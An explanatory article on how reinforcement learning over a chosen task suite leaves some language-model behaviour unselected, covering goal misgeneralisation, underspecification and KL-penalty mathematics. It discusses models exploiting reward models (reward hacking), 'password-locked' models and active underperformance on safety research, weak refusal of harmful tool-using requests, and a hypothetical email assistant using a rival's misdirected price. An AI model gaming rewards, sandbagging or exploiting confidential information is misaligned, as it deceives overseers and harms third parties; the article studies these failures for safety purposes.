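# Gaps in training tasks: how reinforcement learning on a chosen task suite can leave capabilities and behaviours unselected

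## Training a model on a chosen set of tasks

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies train these models in stages. In one of the later stages, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks chosen by the developer, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Customers then use the finished model for many other tasks, involving spreadsheets, inboxes, contracts and code. Some of this work resembles none of the tasks the developer chose, so training has never rewarded good behaviour or penalised bad behaviour on it. The model may still do well, but it may also do something the developer would have trained out if it had appeared during training.

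### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model reads a very large amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. NVIDIA used 20 trillion tokens of web pages, code, academic papers, legal texts and other material for the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). After pretraining, a model has learned a great deal and will continue any text it receives. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or produce more questions, since either can follow a question on a web page.

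Supervised fine-tuning makes the pretrained model more like an assistant. The model still predicts tokens, but it now learns to imitate example conversations and worked tasks, many of them written by other models. Its own outputs are not scored at this stage. NVIDIA's examples included about 370,000 command-line sessions and about 135,000 safe responses to risky prompts, in seven languages.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead of from examples. The task suite is the set of tasks, with their graders, chosen for this training. Training changes the model's policy, which is the rule, possibly random, that the model uses to turn a situation into a response or an action. The order of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can vary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence,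 describes giving the largest model reinforcement learning first and then a final round of supervised fine-tuning to fix remaining weaknesses.

### One task through the loop

In a software repair task, for example, the prompt is an instruction to fix a fault in a given code repository. The environment supplies the files, a command line and anything else the model can act on. The grader, applied at the end, is a set of tests that the model cannot see.

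The model attempts each task many times. NVIDIA sampled 16 attempts for each prompt, and the K2 Team sampled between 8 and 128, depending on the kind of task. The attempts differ because the model's output is partly random. One might begin by reproducing the fault, another might rewrite the wrong function, and a third might fix the fault but break something else. In NVIDIA's software training, an attempt could run to 200 turns of commands and replies. The tests then run, and the attempt earns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the same loop for reasoning puzzles, also with a grade of 1 or 0.

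Suppose four of the sixteen attempts pass, so the average score is 0.25. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt's score with that average. The update then makes the steps of the four successful attempts more probable and the steps of the other twelve less probable. It does not identify why the four succeeded. If all four began by reproducing the fault, the model becomes more likely to do that, and also more likely to repeat any irrelevant mannerism they shared.

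When every attempt at a task passes, or every attempt fails, comparing the attempts gives no training signal. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the industry for the research group Epoch AI, and found that developers chose tasks with this in mind. Several wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The K2 Team removed reasoning problems that its starting model already solved at least seven times out of eight. A suite therefore leans towards tasks that the model can sometimes do.

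Training scores only the model's attempts at tasks in the suite, but each update changes parameters that the model uses for everything. Training on one kind of task can therefore improve or worsen the model's behaviour on another, an effect called transfer.

### What the suites contain

Developers started with mathematics and programming tasks because a program can check the answers. Some still use only tasks that can be checked this way. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program can unambiguously check the answer to every prompt in that model's suite, so its developers didn't need to train a separate model to do the grading.

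Training on chat requires a model to do the grading, because no program can check whether a reply to a worried customer is a good one. Developers collect human judgements about which of two replies is better and train this second model, called the reward model, to predict them. NVIDIA's version compares two replies to the same conversation and scores both. Its grades are less reliable than a passed test. NVIDIA found that its models increasingly exploited the reward model's weaknesses as they grew more capable. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting high reward through actions the designers did not intend.

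By 2026 a large share of the tasks involved using tools. NVIDIA's list covers terminal use, office work, software engineering, search, mathematics, science, safety, chat, long documents and instruction following. *InfiX-V1* (2026) has a similar list, with mathematics, code, science, chat and writing alongside terminal, software and general agent work. The K2 Team trained a separate specialist model in each of five domains and then merged them into one.

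| Domain in *K2-Horizon* | What the model does | What produces the grade | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Answers questions that take several searches | A language model compares the answer with the known one | 32 |
| Tool use | Works on a live database, sometimes with a simulated customer | Checks on the final state of the database, plus a language model | 128 |
| Knowledge work | Builds documents and other files in a sandbox | A language model inspects the files against criteria | 32 |
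| Reasoning | Solves problems, mainly in mathematics, science and coding | Fixed rules, with a language model where rules fail | 16 |
| Instruction following | Obeys odd formatting demands; answers or declines factual questions | Fixed rules and a language model | 8 |

These choices affect what the trained model does well. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), researchers trained the same small model several times on 5,000 prompts. The version trained only on mathematics scored 64.2 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat, and 79.8 on a standard mathematics test. A version trained on half mathematics and half chat scored 76.3 on Arena-Hard and slightly higher on the mathematics test, at 81.0.

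### Why suites have gaps

Some work is hard to grade automatically. A test can check whether a repair works, but not whether the next programmer will be able to maintain the code. One researcher made a similar complaint to Barber and Denain, that many solutions pass but some are better engineering than others. A research plan whose value will only show in three years is even harder to grade. Developers can give such judgements to a language model with a list of criteria, as the K2 Team did for office documents, but the grader may make mistakes, or the model being trained may learn to produce whatever it scores highly. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the quality they most wanted in a task.

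Records of real use would be the obvious guide to what people do with a model, but businesses and individuals often do not share their conversations and files with the developer. There are exceptions, such as the coding company Cursor, which Barber and Denain say can build tasks from its users' data. But a good deal of training uses imitations, such as a copy of a shopping site or of an office program filled with plausible records. One researcher at a lab told Barber and Denain that many of the copied websites were too buggy to be useful.

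Even with perfect access, nobody could list every task a model might face. An assistant with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs of tools, and the users, documents and instructions vary too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of safety training at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concede that they cannot "enumerate and train on every possible scenario" in which a model might act badly. In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) address the problem by assembling environments from reusable parts, which gave them 5,465 environments across 223 business applications. Their premise is that "an agent can learn only what its environments can pose and check". This is about right for what the reward can act on directly, but slightly too strong for what an agent can learn, because training on some tasks can transfer to others.

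Cost is another constraint. The people Barber and Denain spoke to put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, so ten thousand tasks would cost between $2 million and $20 million to write. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported a price of about $20,000 for a replica of one website, and said that OpenAI had bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Running the tasks adds a further cost, which one estimate cited by Barber and Denain puts at about $2,400 per task for computing, so even tasks that exist may go unused. Training for *Avalon-M1* (2026) used 30,509 of the 2.2 million tasks in its 147 environments, or about 1.4 percent. Adding more kinds of task also leaves less practice on each. NVIDIA found that as its environments multiplied, each domain supplied only a few samples to any one update, and the signal for that domain weakened.

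### A model with an email account

A developer might carefully train a model's conduct in conversation using a suite of thousands of chats in which a user asks for something dubious, such as a threatening letter, a way around a safety rule, or help reading a partner's messages. A reward model scores each reply, and by the end of training the model declines the requests it should decline and often suggests something better. None of these chats involves tools, so the model can only write a reply to a person who is there to read it.

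A business now gives this model an email account, with tools to search, send, forward and delete, and tells it to win a contract by Friday. The inbox contains a message that a rival firm sent there by mistake, with the rival's price attached. If a user had asked in chat whether it was all right to use that price, the model would have advised against it. Here the model finds the price while working, without anyone asking about it, and it can underbid the rival by one percent, delete the message, write to the sender, or tell the business.

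Coverage is the extent to which the task suite contains the kinds of situation the model will meet in use. In this example, coverage is good for dubious requests in chat and close to nil for temptations that arise while the model acts on its own. A coverage gap is a kind of situation missing from the suite, such as these temptations. A coverage shift is the change from the mix of tasks in training to a mix in use that includes such situations. What the model does with the rival's price is unselected behaviour, because no training task elicited it and so no reward has favoured or penalised it.

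Unselected behaviour can still be good. The model may behave in the inbox as it does in chat. It may instead do what an ambitious employee does in the novels and news stories of its pretraining text, or follow a habit that was rewarded in its office tasks, where finishing the job earned the whole reward. Chat scores cannot be used to tell which it will do, because a model of any of these kinds would have scored the same in chat. The example is realistic, since Kutasov and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the environments for teaching harmlessness were chats without tools.

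Developers have since begun to fill this gap. NVIDIA, for instance, trained one specialist model on tasks in which a tool returns a document containing a hidden hostile instruction, and the grader checks whether the model follows it. These tasks cover an attacker who plants orders in a case file, but not a rival's misdirected price list, which contains no orders.

### Relying on transfer

Developers rely on transfer for everything the suite leaves out. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe the standard practice as training on a curated suite "with the expectation that improvements on this suite will transfer" to a broader and different mix of uses. Developers also try to make transfer more likely. For example, the K2 Team randomised tool names and prompt wording in its search and office tasks so that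 the model's skill would not depend on one particular interface.

Training on a chosen set of tasks often improves a model's performance on other tasks too. None of the K2 Team's five training domains included tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, a test of long jobs at the command line, yet the merged model's score there rose from 37.8 to 46.1 percent. The test was still fairly similar to some of the training, since the office tasks also used a command line.

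None of the tasks that Jiang and colleagues built rewarded declining a request. After supervised fine-tuning on these tasks, two models became worse at recognising requests that their tools could not serve, with scores on a standard test falling from 83.2 to 75.0 and from 84.6 to 79.4. A third model, trained with reinforcement learning on the same environments, scored almost the same as before (79.7 to 79.4).

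The K2 Team's safety tests come closest to the email example. In chat, the team's largest model scored 0.976 out of 1 for refusing plainly harmful requests. When given tools, it fully refused 58.2 percent of 194 direct harmful requests. The two tests used different requests, so the difference does not cleanly measure how much refusal behaviour failed to transfer. Within the second test, the model refused 84.3 percent of requests that stated their harmful purpose, but only 30 percent of those where the harm lay in file operations and 23.1 percent of those that involved running malicious code. Rival models did about as badly on malicious code. The team concluded that refusal training in chat had carried over only in part, and that the model was recognising the vocabulary of an attack more than the meaning of the actions it was about to take.

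## How a coverage gap differs from ordinary out-of-distribution error

The K2 Team's largest model refused almost all plainly harmful requests in chat but far fewer once it had tools. It may have been unable to recognise harm in a series of file operations, or it may have been able to, but its training had never linked recognising harm to refusing while using tools. Both explanations would produce the same refusal rate, but a developer would fix the two problems differently.

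### New proportions and new situations

In machine learning, a distribution is the mix of inputs a model meets, including how often each kind occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix in training and the mix in use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets in which such shifts arise naturally. They write both mixes as weighted sums over one list of domains:

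$P^{train} = \sum_d q_d^{train} P_d$ and $P^{test} = \sum_d q_d^{test} P_d$

Here $P_d$ is the distribution of inputs within domain $d$, such as one hospital or one region of the world, and $q_d$ is that domain's share of the mix.

Sometimes the training data includes every domain the model will later face, but in different proportions. In one of the datasets, a model identifies land use from satellite photographs after training on images from every region. Its accuracy is 55.3 percent on the Americas and 32.8 percent on Africa, so someone who uses it mainly in Africa gets much lower accuracy than the average. In other datasets, some domains are missing from training. For example, a model learns to find tumours in tissue slides from a few hospitals, then has to find them in slides from a different hospital.

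Importance weighting is a standard correction for situations that occur in different proportions in training and in use. Suppose contract work makes up 1 percent of a task suite and 20 percent of use. The correction counts each contract task 20 times, the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, show that this gives the right average loss as long as training contains everything that occurs in use. If some situations never occur in training, the weighted sum leaves them out, and Fang and colleagues prove that it then always understates the true loss. Their remedy is to add labelled examples of the missing situations to training.

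A coverage shift always involves situations that make up none, or almost none, of the training suite. Usually the suite partly overlaps with what customers ask for. For example, it might include competition mathematics that few customers need but leave out the rival's misdirected price list.

### A missing skill or an unmade choice

A model can fail in two different ways in a new kind of situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both in one agent. The agent moves through a simulated landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it learns to follow a partner that knows the order.

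When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is ordinary out-of-distribution error, because what the agent had learned about steering did not extend to an inverted picture. When they instead swapped the partner for one that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered well and followed the partner around every obstacle. But it collected repeated penalties, even though its inputs included them, and scored worse than if it had stood still. This second failure reflects a coverage gap. Following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order had earned the same reward throughout training, so training did not select for one over the other.

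The second failure is a coverage failure, in which the model may well have the skill it needs, but no training task distinguished a policy that uses the skill properly from one that doesn't. When the resulting behaviour looks like competent pursuit of the wrong goal, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and that its behaviour fit some other goal and not the intended one. They don't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

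Language models can fail this way too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked dialogues in which it evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has none, Gopher asked "What's 6?", and on being told, answered 8. The arithmetic was never the problem. The examples fitted "ask for what is missing" and "always ask something first" equally well. (No reinforcement learning took place here; the ten dialogues played the part of the training suite.)

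### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe the best-known case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and pits, and earns points only for touching a coin, which is worth 10. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, against a wall.

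The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the pits, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To find out what it was heading for, they made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, which fits a goal of moving right better than a goal of reaching the wall.

Some agents touched the moved coin, mostly by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later attempt to fix the problem, reports that a conventionally trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a program that made random rightward moves.

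Langosco and colleagues next varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, from none up to 20 percent. At 2 percent, or about 2,000 of 100,000 levels, the failure was already much rarer, and further increases made it rarer still. The other 98,000 levels varied enormously in their pits and enemies, which taught the agent to run the levels well but not to pursue the coin. The experiment is still a common example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how a model can learn the wrong lesson from its training.

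The 2 percent figure does not carry over to other tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ran similar experiments with a mouse in a maze. When the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training kept producing mice that ran to the corner until about 10 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10 percent in a maze with keys and chests, but only 1 percent in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

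They also prove that a few such levels may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Scores range from 0 to 1, and α is the share of training levels on which the wrong goal and the right one call for different behaviour. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops within some distance ε of the best possible score, so if α is no larger than ε, it can stop at this policy. With α at 0.01 and ε at 0.02, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If every level it meets after training separates the two goals, and it can lose more than half a point on each, its average loss there can exceed 0.5. The proof shows only that training could end at such a policy, but in the mazes it sometimes does.

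### Equal scores, different models

The same thing happens without any game or goal. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is an epidemic in which infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Setting β to 0.5 and D to 4 gives a growth rate of 0.25 a day, and so does setting β to 0.35 and D to 10, so both pairs fit the first weeks equally well. Yet under the standard equations, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 15 percent with the first pair and about 36 percent with the second.

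D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in large neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the arbitrary choices in training. On the usual test the 50 averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on the usual test barely predicted its score on the pixelated pictures. A larger network, first trained on a much bigger set of images, was more accurate throughout, but its scores still varied by 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures, compared with 0.1 on the usual test.

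Training sometimes favours a bad rule rather than leaving the choice of rule open. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so the best-scoring model had to use it, and any well-trained model would share the fault. They call this a structural failure, whereas they treat variation between identically trained models as the sign of underspecification.

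CoinRun complicates that test. In the 2022 conference version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across ten random seeds. The reward did not distinguish between running right and seeking the coin, but training produced agents that ran right every time, presumably because "move right" is easier to learn. Agreement across the ten runs is therefore no evidence that the reward determined the behaviour.

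It is also hard to predict which way the choice will go. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents with the same learning algorithm and found that they usually favoured shape over colour. Still, a simple ranking of objects, fitted to some of an agent's choices, predicted which object it would favour in 89.73 percent of the pairs left out. Goals from an early stage of training also continued to influence agents that had since trained on something else. Unselected behaviour can therefore be orderly and can depend on earlier training that the final reward does not reveal.

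### Passive and active failures

Lennie Wells, a co-author of the conditional-policy experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues, also distinguishes passive from active generalisation failures. In a passive failure, the familiar kind, the model has memorised its training data, relies on a statistical quirk, or cannot handle an unfamiliar setting. In an active failure, some process inside the model makes its performance worse than it would otherwise be. Wells worries most about a model that could do a piece of AI safety research well but does it badly because the task does not resemble training.

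Wells rightly avoids the word "deliberate". A model might underperform because it has a plan, but it might also be imitating stories about treacherous machines or repeating a habit that was rewarded in training. The failure is active because something is suppressing better performance. In principle, researchers can check this by disabling the suspected process and seeing whether performance improves.

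The upside-down agent failed passively. The running agent in CoinRun is harder to classify. It clearly had the skills to reach most coins, but nobody has shown that its tendency to run right was suppressing a coin-seeking policy. Without that tendency, it might just stand still. So a coverage failure need not be active. The inbox assistant might underbid its rival simply because that is its pretrained default, with no better policy being suppressed.

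### Three tests

A developer who sees a model fail in use can run some experiments to find out whether the skill is missing.

One test is to keep the question fixed and change only its context, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation. Barzdukas and colleagues used identical multiple-choice questions under two different labels, so that no difference in accuracy could come from the questions. For the email assistant, a tester could paste the rival's message into a chat, ask what to do with it, and compare the advice with what the model does when it finds the message in the inbox. Good advice in chat would show that the model has the judgement.

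However, context is rarely as neutral as a label. Asking about the message in chat already hints that something is wrong with it, while in the inbox the model sees it among forty other messages and has a deadline to meet. A model might fail in the inbox because long inputs degrade its reasoning, which is an ordinary error. The tester also has to guess which part of the context matters. If the model's behaviour depends on whether it has tools, changing the date on the email won't reveal that.

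Another test is to look for the skill under a different prompt. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it can be "quickly tuned" to do it, through a better prompt or a little extra training. A clearer instruction, a worked example or a request to list the ethical problems first may bring out a skill the model did not show unprompted. Success is evidence that the model already had the skill, unless the prompt itself supplied what was missing, as a worked example easily can. Failure is much weaker evidence that the skill is absent. Barzdukas and colleagues mention "password-locked" models, which researchers build to perform badly unless the prompt contains a certain password. Someone without the password could try thousands of prompts and wrongly conclude that the model lacked the skill.

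The third test is to train the model briefly on the gap and see how fast performance returns. A model that already has the skill should need far less training than one that has to acquire it. But there is no agreed threshold for "fast", and a strong model may pick up a simple new skill from a handful of examples. Slow recovery can mislead as well. Reinforcement learning has nothing to build on if every attempt fails, even when the model could do the task in another setting, so a few demonstrations make for a fairer test. Quick recovery may also be narrow. When Barzdukas and colleagues trained one of their specially built models on questions labelled 2025, it recovered on those and went on failing questions labelled 2027. (The agents that saw 2 percent random coins do not count as a test of this kind, because they had those levels from the start of training.)

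The three are stronger evidence together than any one is alone. If a model gives good advice in chat, behaves well in the inbox after a one-line reminder, and needs only fifty examples to behave well without it, a missing skill probably doesn't explain its original failure in the inbox.

### Is every out-of-distribution error a coverage gap?

One could object that the two kinds of error are the same. The agent would have learned to handle upside-down views if the suite had contained them. By this reasoning, every error on unfamiliar input comes from a coverage gap, because the suite left that input out.

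This is partly right, because the two failures are alike in what the reward leaves open. In the general framework of Shah and colleagues, misgeneralisation can occur whenever two settings of a model's parameters do equally well in training but behave differently in use. That includes the upside-down agent, since another setting of its parameters would have scored just as well in training and also handled the flip.

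A coverage gap is something missing from the training suite. The suite's contents don't determine whether a model that meets the gap lacks the needed skill, has it but does something else, or behaves well. A model can also make errors when the mix of inputs shifts, even without a gap. For example, the African satellite images were in the training data, but the model still performed poorly on them.

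The objection also doesn't distinguish between kinds of coverage. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, reports that with enough levels and enough training its agents learned to play every level almost perfectly. Adding levels of the same kind made the agents more skilled, but no number of them would have taught the agents to seek the coin itself, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level.

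### Where the line blurs

Rarity is one difficulty. Koh and colleagues note that a domain may appear in training so seldom that it is neither properly covered nor properly absent. The maze results illustrate this roughly, since placing the cheese outside its corner in 5 percent of levels would nominally count as coverage but was not enough. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in a game where an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. They trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. It earned reward for apples and never for shields, so training contained the information it needed. In longer episodes, it still collected shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone.

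A single fault can also be both kinds of failure. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose a target and then pursue it. An agent that misjudges which targets it can reach lacks a skill, and therefore also pursues targets it shouldn't. The K2 Team's model may have a similar fault, since recognising that a series of harmless-looking commands adds up to an attack is a skill, and refusing the attack mostly depends on that skill.

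The formal definitions don't remove the vagueness. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if reward is low and the agent's path looks more like the work of a goal optimiser than of a fixed rule. This test sorted constructed paths correctly in a small grid, giving a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong goal came from a goal optimiser and 0.07 for a path that got lost. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't specify how low the reward must be.

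The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. A missing skill requires practice, often a lot of it, or a more capable model, but if training has not selected between competing policies, it needs tasks on which those policies earn different rewards, and a few well-chosen ones may be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a second program to pick out the levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner maze, this prevented the failure when only 1 percent of levels were informative, whereas ordinary training had needed 10 percent. When no levels were informative, the program could help only if it was able to create informative ones by editing others.

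The method also assumes that the reward is correct on these unusual levels. This is easy in a maze, because the program can check whether the mouse reached the cheese. For the rival's price list, someone has to decide what the assistant should do and then build a grader that can recognise it.

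## What the reward leaves undetermined

No reward determines what the email assistant does with the rival's price, so something else must. A little mathematics shows what that could be.

### The objective stops at the suite

Let x stand for a situation, y for a response, π(y|x) for the probability that policy π gives that response, and r(x, y) for the grade. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

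$J(\pi) = \sum_{x \in S} D(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$

S is the task suite, and D(x) is how often training draws task x. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) writes the training objective as a plain average over N training prompts.

Every x in the sum comes from the suite. Two policies that behave identically on the suite therefore get the same J, even if, outside it, one reports the rival's email and the other uses the price. Neither longer training on the same tasks nor a more accurate grader separates them.

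Infinitely many policies can tie for the best reward. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander et al., 2024) studies a system whose state is a list of numbers, with a controller trained to bring them all to zero. When the starting states used in training leave some directions out, infinitely many controllers reach the lowest possible training cost. These controllers all act the same way on the training states but differ arbitrarily in the missing directions.

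### A separate entry for every situation

The simplest policy to analyse is a table. Each situation has its own row of adjustable numbers θ(x, y), one per response, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the row into probabilities. Training moves each number along its gradient, the rate at which J changes with that number:

$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(x,y)} = D(x)\, \pi(y \mid x)\, [\, r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\, ]$

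Here r̄(x) is the policy's average reward in situation x. A response becomes more likely if its reward is above that average. When x is outside the suite, D(x) is zero, so the gradient is zero and the row for x never changes. If the assistant had an even chance of using the rival's price before training, it still does afterwards, however well it has learned to behave in chat.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches the same result with an agent that learns by counting. In each situation, the agent chooses between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. If it has met a situation n times and the environment rewarded the task k of those times, it chooses the task with probability (α + k)/(α + β + n), where α and β set its initial leaning. After 20,000 rounds of training on 144 situations, it chose the task about 0.7 percent of the time in situations where people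 never reward the task over the rule. In a new situation of the same kind, with a more valuable task than any it had met, n and k are both zero, so the probability of choosing the task is α/(α + β). That was 50 percent with one initial setting and 20 percent with another.

An agent trains on more situations than its opening prompts, because it meets others while it works. Razin and colleagues prove that their controller keeps its initial setting, which is to do nothing, in every direction at right angles to all the states it reaches in training. But they also construct a system that carries a single starting state through every direction. With five dimensions and 20 steps, the trained controller's squared error in directions outside its starting state is at most about 10 percent of what it would be if the controller did nothing there. However, their cost function counts every state along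 the way. By contrast, if a coding agent comes across a stray password during a repair and the tests check only the repair, the agent learns nothing useful about passwords.

### The penalty for moving away from the start

Developers often subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. One reason is to limit reward hacking. The usual measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

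$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$

Training penalises the KL divergence between the policy π and the starting policy π₀, which is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart. On each suite prompt, the best policy maximises average reward minus β times this divergence, where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

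*EXACT* (2026) derives the solution for a single prompt. The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a constant λ to the problem. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

$r(x,y) - \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + 1 \right] + \lambda = 0$

and solving for π gives

$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$

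where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. So the best policy is the starting policy with each response scaled up according to its reward. Suppose good conduct earns 1, bad conduct earns 0 and β is 0.25. The odds of good conduct rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes an even chance to 98 percent.

Training multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so they keep their starting proportions, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) points out. Suppose a coding model initially writes a clean repair in 3 percent of attempts and an ugly patch in 9 percent, and both pass the tests. After training, both are more common, but the patch is still three times as likely as the clean repair. Weakening the penalty doesn't change that ratio. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring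 responses among those the starting model could already produce.

The standard objective, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, averages both the reward and the penalty over the training prompts, so it does not favour the starting behaviour on prompts outside the suite. Setting the reward to zero on those prompts would make the exponential in the formula 1 for every response and the starting policy the best one, but only if the penalty covered them too. The table's rows for those prompts stay the same because they have no gradient, and they would stay the same without the penalty.

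A guarantee about other tasks requires measurements on those tasks. *TMS* (2026) proves that the average score on a set of held-out tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by at most the average of √(2·KL), where the KL divergence is measured on the held-out prompts. A divergence of 0.02 on each prompt would limit the change to 0.2. A developer could extend the KL penalty to ungraded prompts from outside the suite, which would keep the model close to its old behaviour there, whether good or bad.

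### When situations share parameters

A language model uses the same parameters in every situation, rather than a separate table row for each. In the simplest model with this property, each situation x has a feature vector f(x), which is a list of numbers. The log-odds of good conduct are w·f(x), where the weights w are the same for all situations. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of good conduct to that of bad conduct, so log-odds of zero mean a 50 percent chance of good conduct.

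Suppose there are two kinds of situation, chat and agentic tasks, whose feature vectors each have length 1. Their overlap c is the vectors' dot product, which lies between −1 and 1. The weights w begin at zero, so the probability of good conduct starts at 50 percent in both. The developer trains only on chat. The gradient of the chat log-odds with respect to w is the chat feature vector, so every update moves w along that vector. When the chat log-odds reach 4, a probability of 98 percent, w equals 4 times the chat vector, and the agentic log-odds are 4c.

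| Overlap c | Good conduct in chat | Agentic log-odds | Good conduct in agentic tasks | Outcome in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0 | 50% | No change |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2 | 88% | Helpful transfer |
| −0.3 | 98% | −1.2 | 23% | Harmful transfer |

The lookup table from earlier corresponds to an overlap of zero between every pair of situations.

Training adds 4c to the agentic log-odds, whatever their starting value. If the overlap c is −0.3, a model that began with 90 percent good conduct in agentic tasks would fall to 73 percent.

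The penalty also reduces transfer to the agentic tasks through the shared weights, whether that transfer is harmful or helpful. Doubling β to 0.5 stops the chat log-odds at 2, a probability of 88 percent. Agentic conduct then falls only to 35 percent with an overlap of −0.3, and rises only to 73 percent with an overlap of 0.5.

A positive overlap helps only if the same response is right in both situations. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) analyses this problem with a more general version of this calculation.

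Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured how much a model's conduct changes when it is trained on an unrelated task. They trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming and tested each on 15 aspects of conduct, including refusals, flattery and power-seeking, for a total of 60 comparisons. After reinforcement learning with a weak penalty (β of 0.005), 47 of the 60 results stayed within 5 percentage points of their starting values, 10 were inconclusive and 3 had clearly shifted. The average change was 1.53 points. All three shifts occurred in one model, which got better at resisting prompts designed to defeat its safety training and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but made up more answers.

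Supervised fine-tuning on the same subjects changed conduct much more, by an average of 4.96 points; 28 measures rose and 30 fell. Adding a penalty to the fine-tuning roughly halved the average change on the two models where Elcock and colleagues tried it, but some of the changes it reduced were improvements.

For reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, "no change" is the most common of the three outcomes, at least in small models, and an unchanged model still has whatever faults it started with. The runs were short, at 150 to 200 updates, with one run for each combination. Elcock and colleagues also averaged the mathematics and programming results, which could hide shifts in opposite directions.

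### What breaks the ties

The starting point matters most when training has little effect on the gap. In the worked example, chat conduct stays at 98 percent if w changes only at right angles to the chat vector. With an overlap of 0.5, some of these changes reduce good conduct in agentic tasks to 12 percent. Training from zero weights never produces such a policy, because it only moves w along the chat vector. But if pretraining has already introduced one of these harmful changes, chat training does not remove it.

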